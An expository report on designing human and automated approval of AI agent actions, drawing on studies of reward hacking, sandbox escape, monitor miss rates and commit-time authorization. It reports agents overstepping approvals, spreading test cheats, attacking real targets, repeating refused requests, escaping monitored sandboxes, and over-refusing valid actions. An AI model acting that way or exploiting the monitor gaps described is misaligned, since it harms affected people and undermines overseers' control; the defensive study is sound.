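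A model that thinks it is being graded may behave better than usual, which would make test results too flattering, but it may also do things in a supposed simulation that it would avoid in reality. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

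A record can also look clean because nobody saw the failures. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, refused in 64% of runs. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of its actual attempts got out without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The models were told to escape, so the test doesn't measure how often they would try on their own, but it does show that a count of recorded failures can be too low. If monitoring catches only half of an agent's failures, 30,000 trials with no recorded failure bound the true rate at 1 in 5,000, and bounding it at 1 in 10,000 takes 60,000 trials.

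Trials in ordinary work are therefore the most convincing. While the agent is still on "one approver", every request is a trial with real consequences, and the hospital can count how often an approver had to correct one. That count excludes errors the approvers miss, so somebody should recheck a random sample of approved requests against the patients' records. After the agent is promoted, the software can keep sending, say, one call in 20 to a person without telling the agent which.

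### Approval by other agents

Agents can review actions cheaply and at any hour, and the six agencies would let several of them approve actions of moderate stakes. This only helps if the approving agents stay honest when the acting agent doesn't, and if they don't all make the same mistake.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on honesty, from 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fool the test and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't finish properly. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. When agents could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" in a shared record, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did.

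Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 encountered an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. This result may not hold in other settings, since Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in another study.

One of the experiments tested something close to approval by an agent. A gpt-5.6-luna reviewer read each submission and passed only 1 of 172 cheats. The same model had cheated readily as a worker, so giving an agent the separate job of checking seems to help a lot. Then 172 workers saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked "rejected", and 59 of them cheated anyway, using the method they had seen there.

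The timing of objections mattered too. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no verdict on the cheat, but 82% did if the record showed it had already been accepted. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96% to 68%.

All of these tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Nobody has shown that a ward agent would pick up a bad habit from a log of approved dose changes. It would still be prudent to hide that log, including refused requests, from the acting agents, although Vaid has not tested whether removing a rejected cheat stops the spread. Hiding the log may not be enough, because *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that cheating also spread between agents through shared memory and plans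 written in ordinary language, and could survive a step in which the system combined or chose among several candidate answers.

Honest reviewers can still be wrong together. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave AI judges pairs of answers and asked which was better. They then worked out how many independent judges a panel was worth, using

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

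where *n* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two styles of prompt each, had an average correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time on the main dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4.

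Correlated errors make a second approver much less effective. If each approver is wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.64% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong in nearly 5% of cases, and the second approver repeats about 60% of the first one's mistakes.

Using a second model from a different company may not fix this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, as did more accurate models. In the later tests by Hossain and colleagues, strong models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as three Gemini models were with each other (0.40). Adding five weaker models to six strong ones did raise the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The exact figures won't transfer from choosing between two written answers to approving a pump change,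 but there is no obvious reason the errors would become independent on a ward.

The five-level scheme therefore lets a reviewing agent stop a call but never counts its review as an approval. A reviewing agent that costs a few cents and catches even a third of the errors is well worth running first, because the human reviewers will then see fewer bad requests. Both approvers for the most dangerous actions should be human, and where possible they should check different evidence rather than both relying on the agent's summary of the patient's chart.

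### How levels fail

A scheme that assigns every known action correctly can still allow actions it should block, probably most often because nobody listed a tool. For example, a supplier's update might add a function called "bulk edit", which the agent can then call because the permission software has no rule against it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that incomplete or outdated allow lists can give agents more access than anyone intended. The git rule at PocketOS had a similar gap. As with reversibility scores, anything unknown should start in the strictest class, which here means that the agent can't use it. This will annoy people whenever a new tool arrives, but their complaints will reveal the missing rule before the agent can use the tool.

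Splitting a large action into small ones gets around any limit that applies only to single calls. Suppose a clinician has approved in advance changes of up to 10% at a time to an infusion pump's rate. Ten such increases in a row take the pump from 8 to nearly 21 millilitres an hour, and each one is within the rule. An agent may do this without intending to evade the limit, by responding to each new reading with another small increase. The limit should therefore apply to the total change from the rate the clinician ordered, and it should cover every agent that can reach the pump. Refunds also need a cumulative limit, because an agent that may refund up to $500 without approval can make 20 refunds of $490.

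Permissions can also become outdated. The six agencies describe a customer-support agent whose software checks its authority only at start-up and keeps using the result after an attacker has taken over one of its components. They want the software to check again for each request. They also describe a purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems, which an attacker uses to approve payments that an ordinary user could not. On the ward, a scheduling agent might ask a pharmacy agent to change an order. The request should carry the scheduling agent's authorization level, because otherwise every agent could act at the level of the most trusted one.

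Any sensible scheme includes a way to bypass the normal approvals in an emergency, such as when the second approver is in surgery. If the emergency route takes ten seconds and the ordinary one takes ten minutes, staff will declare more and more emergencies, for the same understandable reasons that somebody at Petro Rabigh may have had for leaving keys in the program position. Emergency access should expire within minutes, and the hospital should log who invoked it and review each use the next day. The agent should never be able to declare the emergency itself. The hospital should also track the share of approvals that use the emergency route. If it climbs from 2% to 30%, reprimanding staff won't help much, because the ordinary route is too slow or the action is on the wrong level.

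### The EU's oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for the tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with certain exceptions. This requirement is very close to the authorization level with two independent approvers.

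The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it days before the deadline. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law to 24 July, and FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed obligations. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, including some used in critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). An agent that controls infusion pumps would probably fall under the later date if it counts as part of a medical device.

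The general duty requires that people be able to oversee and stop a system, and it doesn't require them to approve each action. A hospital could therefore comply while assigning some of its agent's actions to the "runs alone" level, but it would still have to decide which ones.

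## Designing confirmations that catch errors

Requiring approval protects a patient only if the approver notices when a request is wrong. The largest recent test suggests that people who approve an agent's commands one at a time usually don't notice the wrong ones.

### The Claude Code experiment

Claude Code used to ask its user before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing those prompts with "auto mode", an automated reviewer that blocks calls it judges dangerous, and auto mode has since become the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence behind the change, which comes from a coding study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a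 clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed about the same throughout.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only 6 that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), barely more than auto mode stopped alone. If their errors were independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They caught 6, so the commands that auto mode missed were probably harder for people to catch too.

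Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The 97% proves little by itself, because most requests are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous. Their settings are more informative: about 62% of users have at some point switched the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

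The experiment can't show how well a nurse would review dose changes. The testers did only coding tasks, in an environment built for the study, with nothing of their own at stake. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click through prompts quickly. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a careful professional could do several times better and still miss most errors.

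### Why the reviewer's miss rate runs from 11% to 81%

Two other tests of auto mode produced much worse results. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) then tested it independently on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. Of the 253 changes the agent attempted, 142 were unauthorized, and 115 of those went through.

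| Test of auto mode | Dangerous or unauthorized actions | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real cases of overstepping | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous requests, actions that auto mode reviewed | 91 | 70% |
| Ambiguous requests, all actions | 142 | 81% |

The tests differ mainly in how obvious the danger was, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic found that in most of the real cases auto mode missed, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

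Ji and colleagues made the question harder. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computer cluster that also held other people's jobs with similar names. A reviewer can't judge that request properly without knowing who owns each job. Auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic withholds the tool results, including any that show who owns each job, because they could contain malicious instructions.

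Auto mode also doesn't check edits to files inside the project, on the grounds that developers can review them through version control. In the tests, some of those files held the records of jobs and stored objects, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it often edited the file instead. It made 93 changes this way, all without review, and 51 of them were unauthorized. Excluding these changes lowers the miss rate only from 81% to 70%, so the difficulty of the cases explains most of the gap.

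Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they built a stress test and Anthropic measured ordinary work. They also ran each request only once, with one model, on the version of auto mode available in April. A hospital should still expect results closer to the stress test's if its agent often has to choose between similar targets, such as two patients with the same surname. Anthropic has since started giving auto mode's reviewer some facts about the current state, such as the project's status before a command that could discard unsaved work.

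None of these results meets the usual standard for a protection layer, which must fail no more than one time in ten. Auto mode missed 11% on the easiest test, just over that limit. The testers missed 86.4%, so a plant could not count them as a protection layer. If the operator in the tank calculation were that inattentive, the accident rate would rise from one in 2,000 years to one in about 230. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on Anthropic's article, Willison (2026) agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts. But he notes that 11% still gets through, and he prefers to run agents without access to tools that could do the harm.

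### Why people stop reading prompts

People respond less to a stimulus as it repeats, an effect psychologists call habituation. Security researchers were studying it in computer warnings long before agents existed. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, by Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, used brain scans and found that visual processing dropped dramatically after only the second exposure to a warning. A warning that changed its appearance each time held attention better. The three experiments in *The Fog of Warnings* showed that people who get used to ordinary notifications also pay less attention to security warnings, unless the warnings look different or need a different kind of response.

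A nurse who has dismissed 60 routine messages tonight may already be partly in the habit of dismissing them when the agent makes its first request. Hospitals already have this problem with drug alerts, and operators of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine learned to press "P" to proceed past error messages in much the same way.

There isn't yet direct proof that habituation explains the testers' decline. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, only hypothesizes that they review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. People may also be making a reasonable bet, since a prompt that has been harmless 50 times will probably be harmless again. Either way, the remedy has to change what the approver sees, because telling people to concentrate won't change the odds that a prompt is harmless or how the brain responds to repetition.

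### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to send fewer prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires with each request, and finds that referring every action to that reviewer can be less safe than referring only some. This result is calculated rather than observed in real people, but it fits the decline Anthropic measured.

Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the actions that a model referred to them. A third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for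 reading private data, spending, sending and deleting.

| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model referred some actions | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off those decisions until a prompt appeared, and then they usually approved the action. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, people had approved 133 at the prompt. When prompted about actions they had earlier said the assistant should never take, they approved them in 24 of 56 cases. Participants in all three groups reported feeling equally in control.

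Nobody had real money or messages at stake, and the study doesn't show why the rule writers approved more. The result is still a reason to be wary of "ask" as a compromise. If a hospital already knows that an agent should never do something, its rule should be "never" rather than "ask".

Yan's participants who were asked to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The actions were too different for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts were few and in plain language, which may have helped.

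Software can also reduce prompts by learning from past answers, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue and shouldn't by itself count as a preference. A nurse's approval of 40 rate changes in a row is a poor reason to stop asking about the next one.

### Approving plans

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, even if they don't always reject them because of danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also suggests that an agent should confirm the goal and scope before it starts. On the ward, a nurse could read "prepare bed 4 for transfer: draft the handover, book a porter, move two infusions to portable pumps" and notice at once that the patient in bed 4 isn't leaving.

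But a plan can't include facts that emerge later. Grigorev's request to remove duplicates was sensible, but the command the agent later chose to carry it out caused the trouble. Approving a plan should therefore cover only its reversible steps, and the agent should ask for separate confirmation just before each irreversible one. In the transfer, the nurse would confirm only the two pump changes, at the bedside.

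### What the prompt should show

Many prompts give the approver almost nothing to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. Some describe the request only as "this action". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving agents. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, including 31 in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect. One such prompt was for the command "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

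Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), Amazon's guidance for interface designers, recommends that a confirmation state the exact resource, the likely consequences and whether anyone can reverse them. It also recommends labeling the button with the action, such as "Delete" instead of "OK", and reserving extra confirmation for serious or irreversible actions.

Suppose the agent at the tank wants to open the feed valve to 40% to meet a production target. Pressure stands at 7.4 bar, and an operator closed the valve an hour ago because the relief valve is out for repair. A bad prompt would look like this:

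> Agent requests permission: write FV-12.SP = 40
>
> [OK] [Cancel] [Don't ask again]

The operator can't tell from this which tank is involved, whether 40 is a large number or why the valve is closed. "Don't ask again" turns one tired click into a standing permission. A better prompt for the same command would be:

> **Open the feed valve on tank 3 from 0% to 40%?**
>
> **The relief valve on this tank is out for repair until 04:00.** M. Ortiz closed the feed at 01:40 for this reason.
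>
> Pressure is 7.4 bar. At 40% it should reach the alarm (8 bar) in about 3 minutes and automatic shutdown (9 bar) in about 8.
>
> You can close the valve again in 20 seconds, but the material already added will stay in the tank.
>
> Agent's stated reason: tonight's production target.
>
> If nobody answers by 02:45, the valve stays closed.
>
> [Open valve to 40%] [Keep valve closed]

The confirmation should show the fact most likely to change the approver's answer right after the question. As with reversibility scores, the software should read the pressure, the repair record and the valve's history directly from their sources. The agent's reason should come late and be labeled as the agent's, since a fluent explanation can persuade people to approve a bad action. Automated review offers some evidence for this. When Anthropic let its automated reviewer read the agent's messages and the tool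 results, the reviewer performed worse on cases where the agent overstepped.

An operator who had to read this longer prompt 50 times a night would soon skip to the buttons, so it suits only the few actions that need it.

### Making approval slower

Highlighting the important line takes little effort, but the effect may not last. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) showed people a convincing but fake request to install software from "Miicr0s0ft". Of those who saw a plain dialog, 61% installed it, compared with 39% of those who saw the publisher's name in yellow on black. In a later experiment, the researchers had participants dismiss the same harmless dialog as many times as they could for several minutes, then changed one field to tell them to click "No".

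| Dialog | Obeyed the new instruction the first time |
|---|---|
| Plain | 14% |
| Yellow-on-black highlighting | 15% |
| Animated highlight, then a forced delay | 59% |
| Retype the field's contents | 73% |

Highlighting lost all its advantage once people were used to it, but designs that made them stop or do something still worked. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cautiously report that the rate of informed decisions was two to three times as high. Their participants were online workers who spent a few minutes answering an artificial dialog, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last on a night shift.

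Retyping worked because people had to copy the field that had changed. If they always had to type "CONFIRM", they would soon do it out of habit. For the valve, the operator might instead have to type "relief valve out". On the ward, a nurse might type the patient's surname and the new rate.

Slowing people down also stops legitimate actions. In another of these experiments, a ten-second delay cut approvals of a dangerous request from 51% to 19% and approvals of a harmless one from 57% to 24%. The delay seems to have made people less willing to approve anything. It should therefore be short and apply only to the risky button, so that "Keep valve closed" always works at once.

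A different kind of delay lets the action go ahead after a countdown unless somebody cancels it. Yan suggests this for reversible actions, though the study didn't test it. It would suit an email held in an outbox for ten minutes but not a drug dose, because a nurse away from the screen would approve the dose without knowing.

### Adding a second reviewer

None of these experiments tested a second person. Even if their mistakes were independent, two people who each miss 86.4% of errors would together miss about 75%. Under the same assumption, two who each miss 11% would together miss about 1.2%. A hospital should therefore improve the prompt before requiring a second signature.

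An automated reviewer can check actions first and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. In Yan's second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them. The confirmation prompts described each action but didn't explain why the model had referred it. Adding the reason seems like an easy improvement, although the study didn't test it.

How many actions to refer to a person depends on how reliably that person refuses bad ones. In the March tests, auto mode's first stage missed only 6.6% of the cases of overstepping, but on its own would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The second stage, which rechecks whatever the first flags, cut the false blocks to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. For irreversible actions, a hospital could replace the second stage with a person. To catch more overstepping than the second stage does, that person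 would have to refuse at least 89% of the bad requests the first stage flagged (0.83 ÷ 0.934). Yan's participants refused 54% of the bad requests they saw, and Anthropic's testers did far worse.

### Planting test prompts

A hospital can test its approvers as Anthropic did, by occasionally planting a request that any attentive person should refuse. The software that runs approved actions must recognize the planted request and discard it even if somebody approves it. It should also never plant one while an urgent request is waiting.

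Poor vigilance can be detected quickly, but confirming good vigilance takes much longer. An approver who catches 90% of bad requests would miss three in a row only one time in 1,000. Showing with 95% confidence that an approver misses fewer than one in ten requires 29 catches without a miss. If a nurse answers 40 prompts a night and one in 50 is a planted bad request, that takes about 36 shifts. Pooling results from ten nurses shortens this to about four nights, but the result then applies to the ward as a whole rather than to any one nurse.

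Planted requests should resemble the errors the agent makes. A nurse can reject an absurd request to run a pump at 900 millilitres an hour without looking at the chart, so a plausible rate for the wrong patient is a better test of whether anyone is checking. Anthropic used its planted command only as a measurement, so it is uncertain whether planting requests regularly would also keep people alert. It might, because bad requests would be less rare.

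### When nobody answers

A confirmation prompt sent at 3 am may well go unanswered. The system can then refuse the request, keep it pending or put the equipment into its safe state, and the right choice depends on the action.

| Request | If nobody answers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Erase old patient records | Refuse, so that the agent must ask again later | Keeping the records does little harm |
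| Order routine supplies | Wait until morning | The request will still make sense then |
| Slow the feed to a tank whose pressure is rising | Close the feed valve (safe state) | Waiting lets the pressure rise further |
| Replace the syringe on a blood-pressure pump | Call a second clinician, then make the switch approved at the start of the shift | Stopping the drug isn't safe |

Silence never counts as approval here. The syringe switch can go ahead only because a clinician agreed to that exact change earlier. Without that agreement, the system has to keep calling people, and the hospital has to make sure someone will come.

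Anthropic's Claude Code stops and asks the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, the program ends. Stopping is reasonable for coding, where an unfinished job can usually wait. But an agent that stopped halfway through moving an infusion from one pump to another could leave neither pump running.

People have to make these choices for each action in advance, because once the silence begins there is nobody to ask, and the agent shouldn't decide, since under pressure to finish it may find a reason to treat silence as consent. They also need to set the time limit in advance, working backwards from the harm. If the tank is at 7.4 bar and rising by 0.2 bar a minute, it will reach the shutdown pressure in eight minutes. Allowing one minute to close the valve and three for a backup operator to respond leaves the first operator four minutes.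 A standard ten-minute limit would expire after the emergency shutdown had already triggered.

*Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents by design look for another route after a person denies a request, so a refusal has to cover the result and not just one command. If an operator refuses to open the feed valve, the agent shouldn't be able to fill the tank through the bypass line. An agent can also get around a refusal by repeating the request. If a reviewer has an independent 89% chance of catching a bad request each time, an agent that asks five times has a 44% chance of getting at least one approval. Real reviewers will often repeat their first answer, which lowers that figure, but the software should still hold a refused request until something relevant has changed, and show the next approver that somebody has already refused it.

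## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An approver can read a good prompt, give the right answer, and still permit the wrong action, because conditions can change before the action runs. Suppose an agent at a chemical plant asks at 14:00 to open a steam valve that warms a section of pipe, line 7. The line is empty, and the supervisor approves. At 14:20, while the agent is busy with other preparations, another crew fills line 7 with liquid propane and closes it at both ends. At 14:30 the agent opens the steam valve, as approved. The propane expands as it warms, and the pipe can burst.

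Neither the agent nor the supervisor has malfunctioned here. If the contents of the line change at random about once every ten hours, the chance of a change during a half-hour wait is about 5%.

### Five conditions at the moment of acting

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a remedy called commit-time authorization. Five conditions must hold at the commit, the last moment when the system can still withhold an action.

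| Condition | For the steam valve | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | The supervisor's approval still stands | The supervisor withdrew it at 14:10 |
| Current premises | Line 7 is still empty | Another crew has filled it |
| Completed dependencies | The leak test has finished | The test is still running |
| Exact match | The request opens valve 7 to 40%, as approved | The request opens valve 9, or opens valve 7 fully |
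| Permitted path | The request comes from a job that is still active | Somebody cancelled the job, but one of its agents is still working |

In the example, only the second condition fails, so software that checked only for a valid approval would open the valve. Dependencies are easy to overlook but common. *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found rules about order, such as running the tests before committing a code change, in the agent instructions of 90% of the software projects it analysed.

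Different systems usually hold these facts. The approval service has the grant, the plant's sensors have the state of the line, and a scheduler has the leak test. In Santos-Grueiro's design, trusted software collects a signed statement of each fact from the system responsible for it. The agent may pass along an approval's reference number, but it can't supply the evidence. A monitor called CommitGate checks the signatures and looks for one approval that meets all five conditions. The service that makes the change then checks again, in the same indivisible operation as the change. A database can do this by locking a record, checking it, writing to it and unlocking it, so nothing else can alter the record between the check and the write.

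The final check of an approval has to be part of the same operation as the change it permits. Santos-Grueiro tested two designs that reread the approval and the record in a separate step just before writing. They stopped all 30 runs in which the approval had lapsed before the reread, but allowed all 30 in which it lapsed just after.

### Why two partial approvals don't make one

Suppose after the crew fills line 7, a second supervisor approves warming the full line on the understanding that its relief valve works. The supervisor then learns that the valve is out for repair and withdraws that approval. Nobody has withdrawn the first approval, which was for an empty line.

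Software that checks the conditions one at a time can now open the valve on a full line, even though nobody currently permits that. It finds a live grant in the first approval and a premise that matches the line's present state in the second. Both are genuine and current, so each check passes.

Santos-Grueiro calls this evidence pooling. The fix is for every signed statement to name its approval, and for the software to accept only a complete set from one approval. A second valid approval still helps, because the valve could open under that approval alone if the second supervisor hadn't withdrawn.

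A computer-checked proof shows that, if issuers are honest and reference numbers are unique, this rule accepts an action only when someone has given a live approval for the current version of the thing the action changes. Checking each condition separately does not guarantee this. Pooling may be rare, since it has so far appeared only in cases built to show it, but adding the names took only 88 lines of code in Santos-Grueiro's test systems.

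### Seventeen flaws in real products

Deployed agents have had simpler versions of these faults. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code.

In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent did. Cursor showed a command but hid its arguments. OpenClaw could get approval to run a command on one machine and then run it on another. Claude Code could install the newest code from a branch when the user had approved a plugin at a fixed version.

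In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve running a script, and the approval would remain valid even if the script was then completely rewritten, as in the line 7 problem. Software that only looked for changes since the approval would have caught these five and missed the other 12, so checking that the action exactly matches what was approved matters at least as much as checking for later changes.

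The collection doesn't show how common such flaws are, since 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw. Each fix also checks only one fact, so the product is still vulnerable if another relevant fact goes unchecked.

### Whether agents notice for themselves

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that their approval has lapsed, using five models on 18 tasks that changed records in test services. The prompt allowed a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through a task, the approval was withdrawn or one of the facts behind it changed. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a plain notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs, out of 36 unless stated, in which the agent finished its task by making an unauthorized change.

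| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's cybersecurity filter refused some of its runs.

The first column overstates how careless the agents were, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, Sonnet still went ahead 9 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 8 times.

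Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. They helped Qwen less, mainly because it often sent the final change together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only when the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and Sonnet in 12. A plant should send the agent a notice when line 7 is filled rather than rely on the agent to check.

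An agent can't notice a change that happens after its last check. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has an approval feature that pauses a request until a person answers. Santos-Grueiro altered the facts during that pause in 23 runs, and LangChain carried out all 28 pending changes without authority. The model was not called between the change in facts and the action, so a better model would not have prevented this.

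An agent can also invalidate one of its approvals by acting on another. All five models sent two changes together when both approvals depended on the same version of a record. The first change altered the record, which invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain ran the second change anyway. At the plant, opening one valve might fill a line that had to be empty for a second approval to be valid.

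Leaving the decision to the model can also block valid actions. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, the software showed each model whether an action was still valid, and the model chose whether to proceed. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with only 4 of 215 invalid actions but refused all 54 valid ones. Sonnet refused every invalid action, but also 32 of the 54 valid ones.

Ordinary performance tests can miss actions that agents take after approval is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro withdrew approval just before the final step in three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents. Four of the models still made the change in all 12 of their runs and got full marks, because the scorer checks only the final database.

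### Checks at the service

The protected services in these experiments allowed no unauthorized changes, but that was almost guaranteed because they enforced the same rule that Santos-Grueiro used to score the results. The more useful findings are about whether agents can still work under such a check and how long the check takes.

In two coding tasks, agents fixed a bug, tested the fix and published it. In some runs, the release service silently withdrew approval for publishing to production. When the service checked only that the code was unchanged, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published without approval in all 12 runs. With the full check, they never did, and all 12 runs with a valid approval succeeded. After the full check refused them, the agents published to a separately approved staging area in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other. Their instructions had named staging as the fallback,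 so these runs don't show whether the agents would have found a permitted route on their own. Qwen and Gemma rarely finished these tasks even with a valid approval, so their results provide little evidence about the checks.

CommitGate adds too little delay to be a problem for a steam valve. Its first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer on average than that of a simpler program enforcing the same policy. The complete sequence, from checking the approval to recording the change, took 47 to 57 milliseconds.

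### One approval, two payments

An approved action can also run twice, even if each token works only once. Suppose a user approves one transfer of $500. The agent gets a single-use token and the bank makes the transfer, but the reply is lost, as in the UndoBench tests, so the agent requests another token. The issuing service grants it because the first token has been used, and the bank sends another $500.

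Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, measured how often agents repeat a request after an uncertain result. Agents did so in 39.8% of 10,152 runs. The rate was 58% after a lost reply, 46% after a timeout, 31% after an ambiguous result and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. Every run included an uncertain result by design, so these rates don't show how often agents repeat requests in ordinary work.

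The remedy is a lasting record of use, tied to the approval instead of the token. Xu and colleagues built a version called CapLease. When the user approves the transfer, the software records the exact action, the approval and the number of permitted uses. Before contacting the bank, it marks the use as "prepared" and gives it a unique key of the kind described earlier. A repeated request leads back to the same record and key, so the bank doesn't pay twice. A user who wants to send another $500 has to approve that transfer separately, which starts a new record.

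CapLease added 0.92 milliseconds on average. In simulated crashes, it prevented duplicate payments only when the receiving service recognized repeated keys. A plain record kept on a server worked as well as CapLease's signed version, so any system that reliably keeps such a record should be enough.

The software also has to recognize when two differently worded requests are for the same action. In a test, rules written for each tool cut missed matches from 13.9% to 0.9% of 324 equivalent pairs, and none of 324 pairs of different actions matched by mistake.

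For the steam valve, a command to open *to* 40% is safer than a command to open *by* 40%, because repeating it doesn't open the valve further. But even that command isn't safe to repeat much later, because it would reopen the valve if an operator had closed it in the meantime. The gateway should therefore treat the approval as used from the first attempt, and get a new one if it can't determine what happened.

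### Credentials for one action

An agent with a permanent token for every valve can act without approval if it finds a route that skips the check. It is safer to give the agent no valve credentials until someone approves a request, and then issue one that permits only the approved action, such as opening valve 7 to 40% once within two minutes. The agent can't use that credential to open valve 9. A token limited in this way could not have been used for the deletion at PocketOS.

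*Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a simple procedure in which the software first turns the full request into a digest, a short code that changes if any detail changes. The approval records that digest, the approver, a single-use number and an expiry time 15 minutes away. Just before acting, the software computes the digest again, rechecks the facts the approver relied on, and stops if anything differs. Afterwards it records what happened and checks that record against the real system rather than the agent's account.

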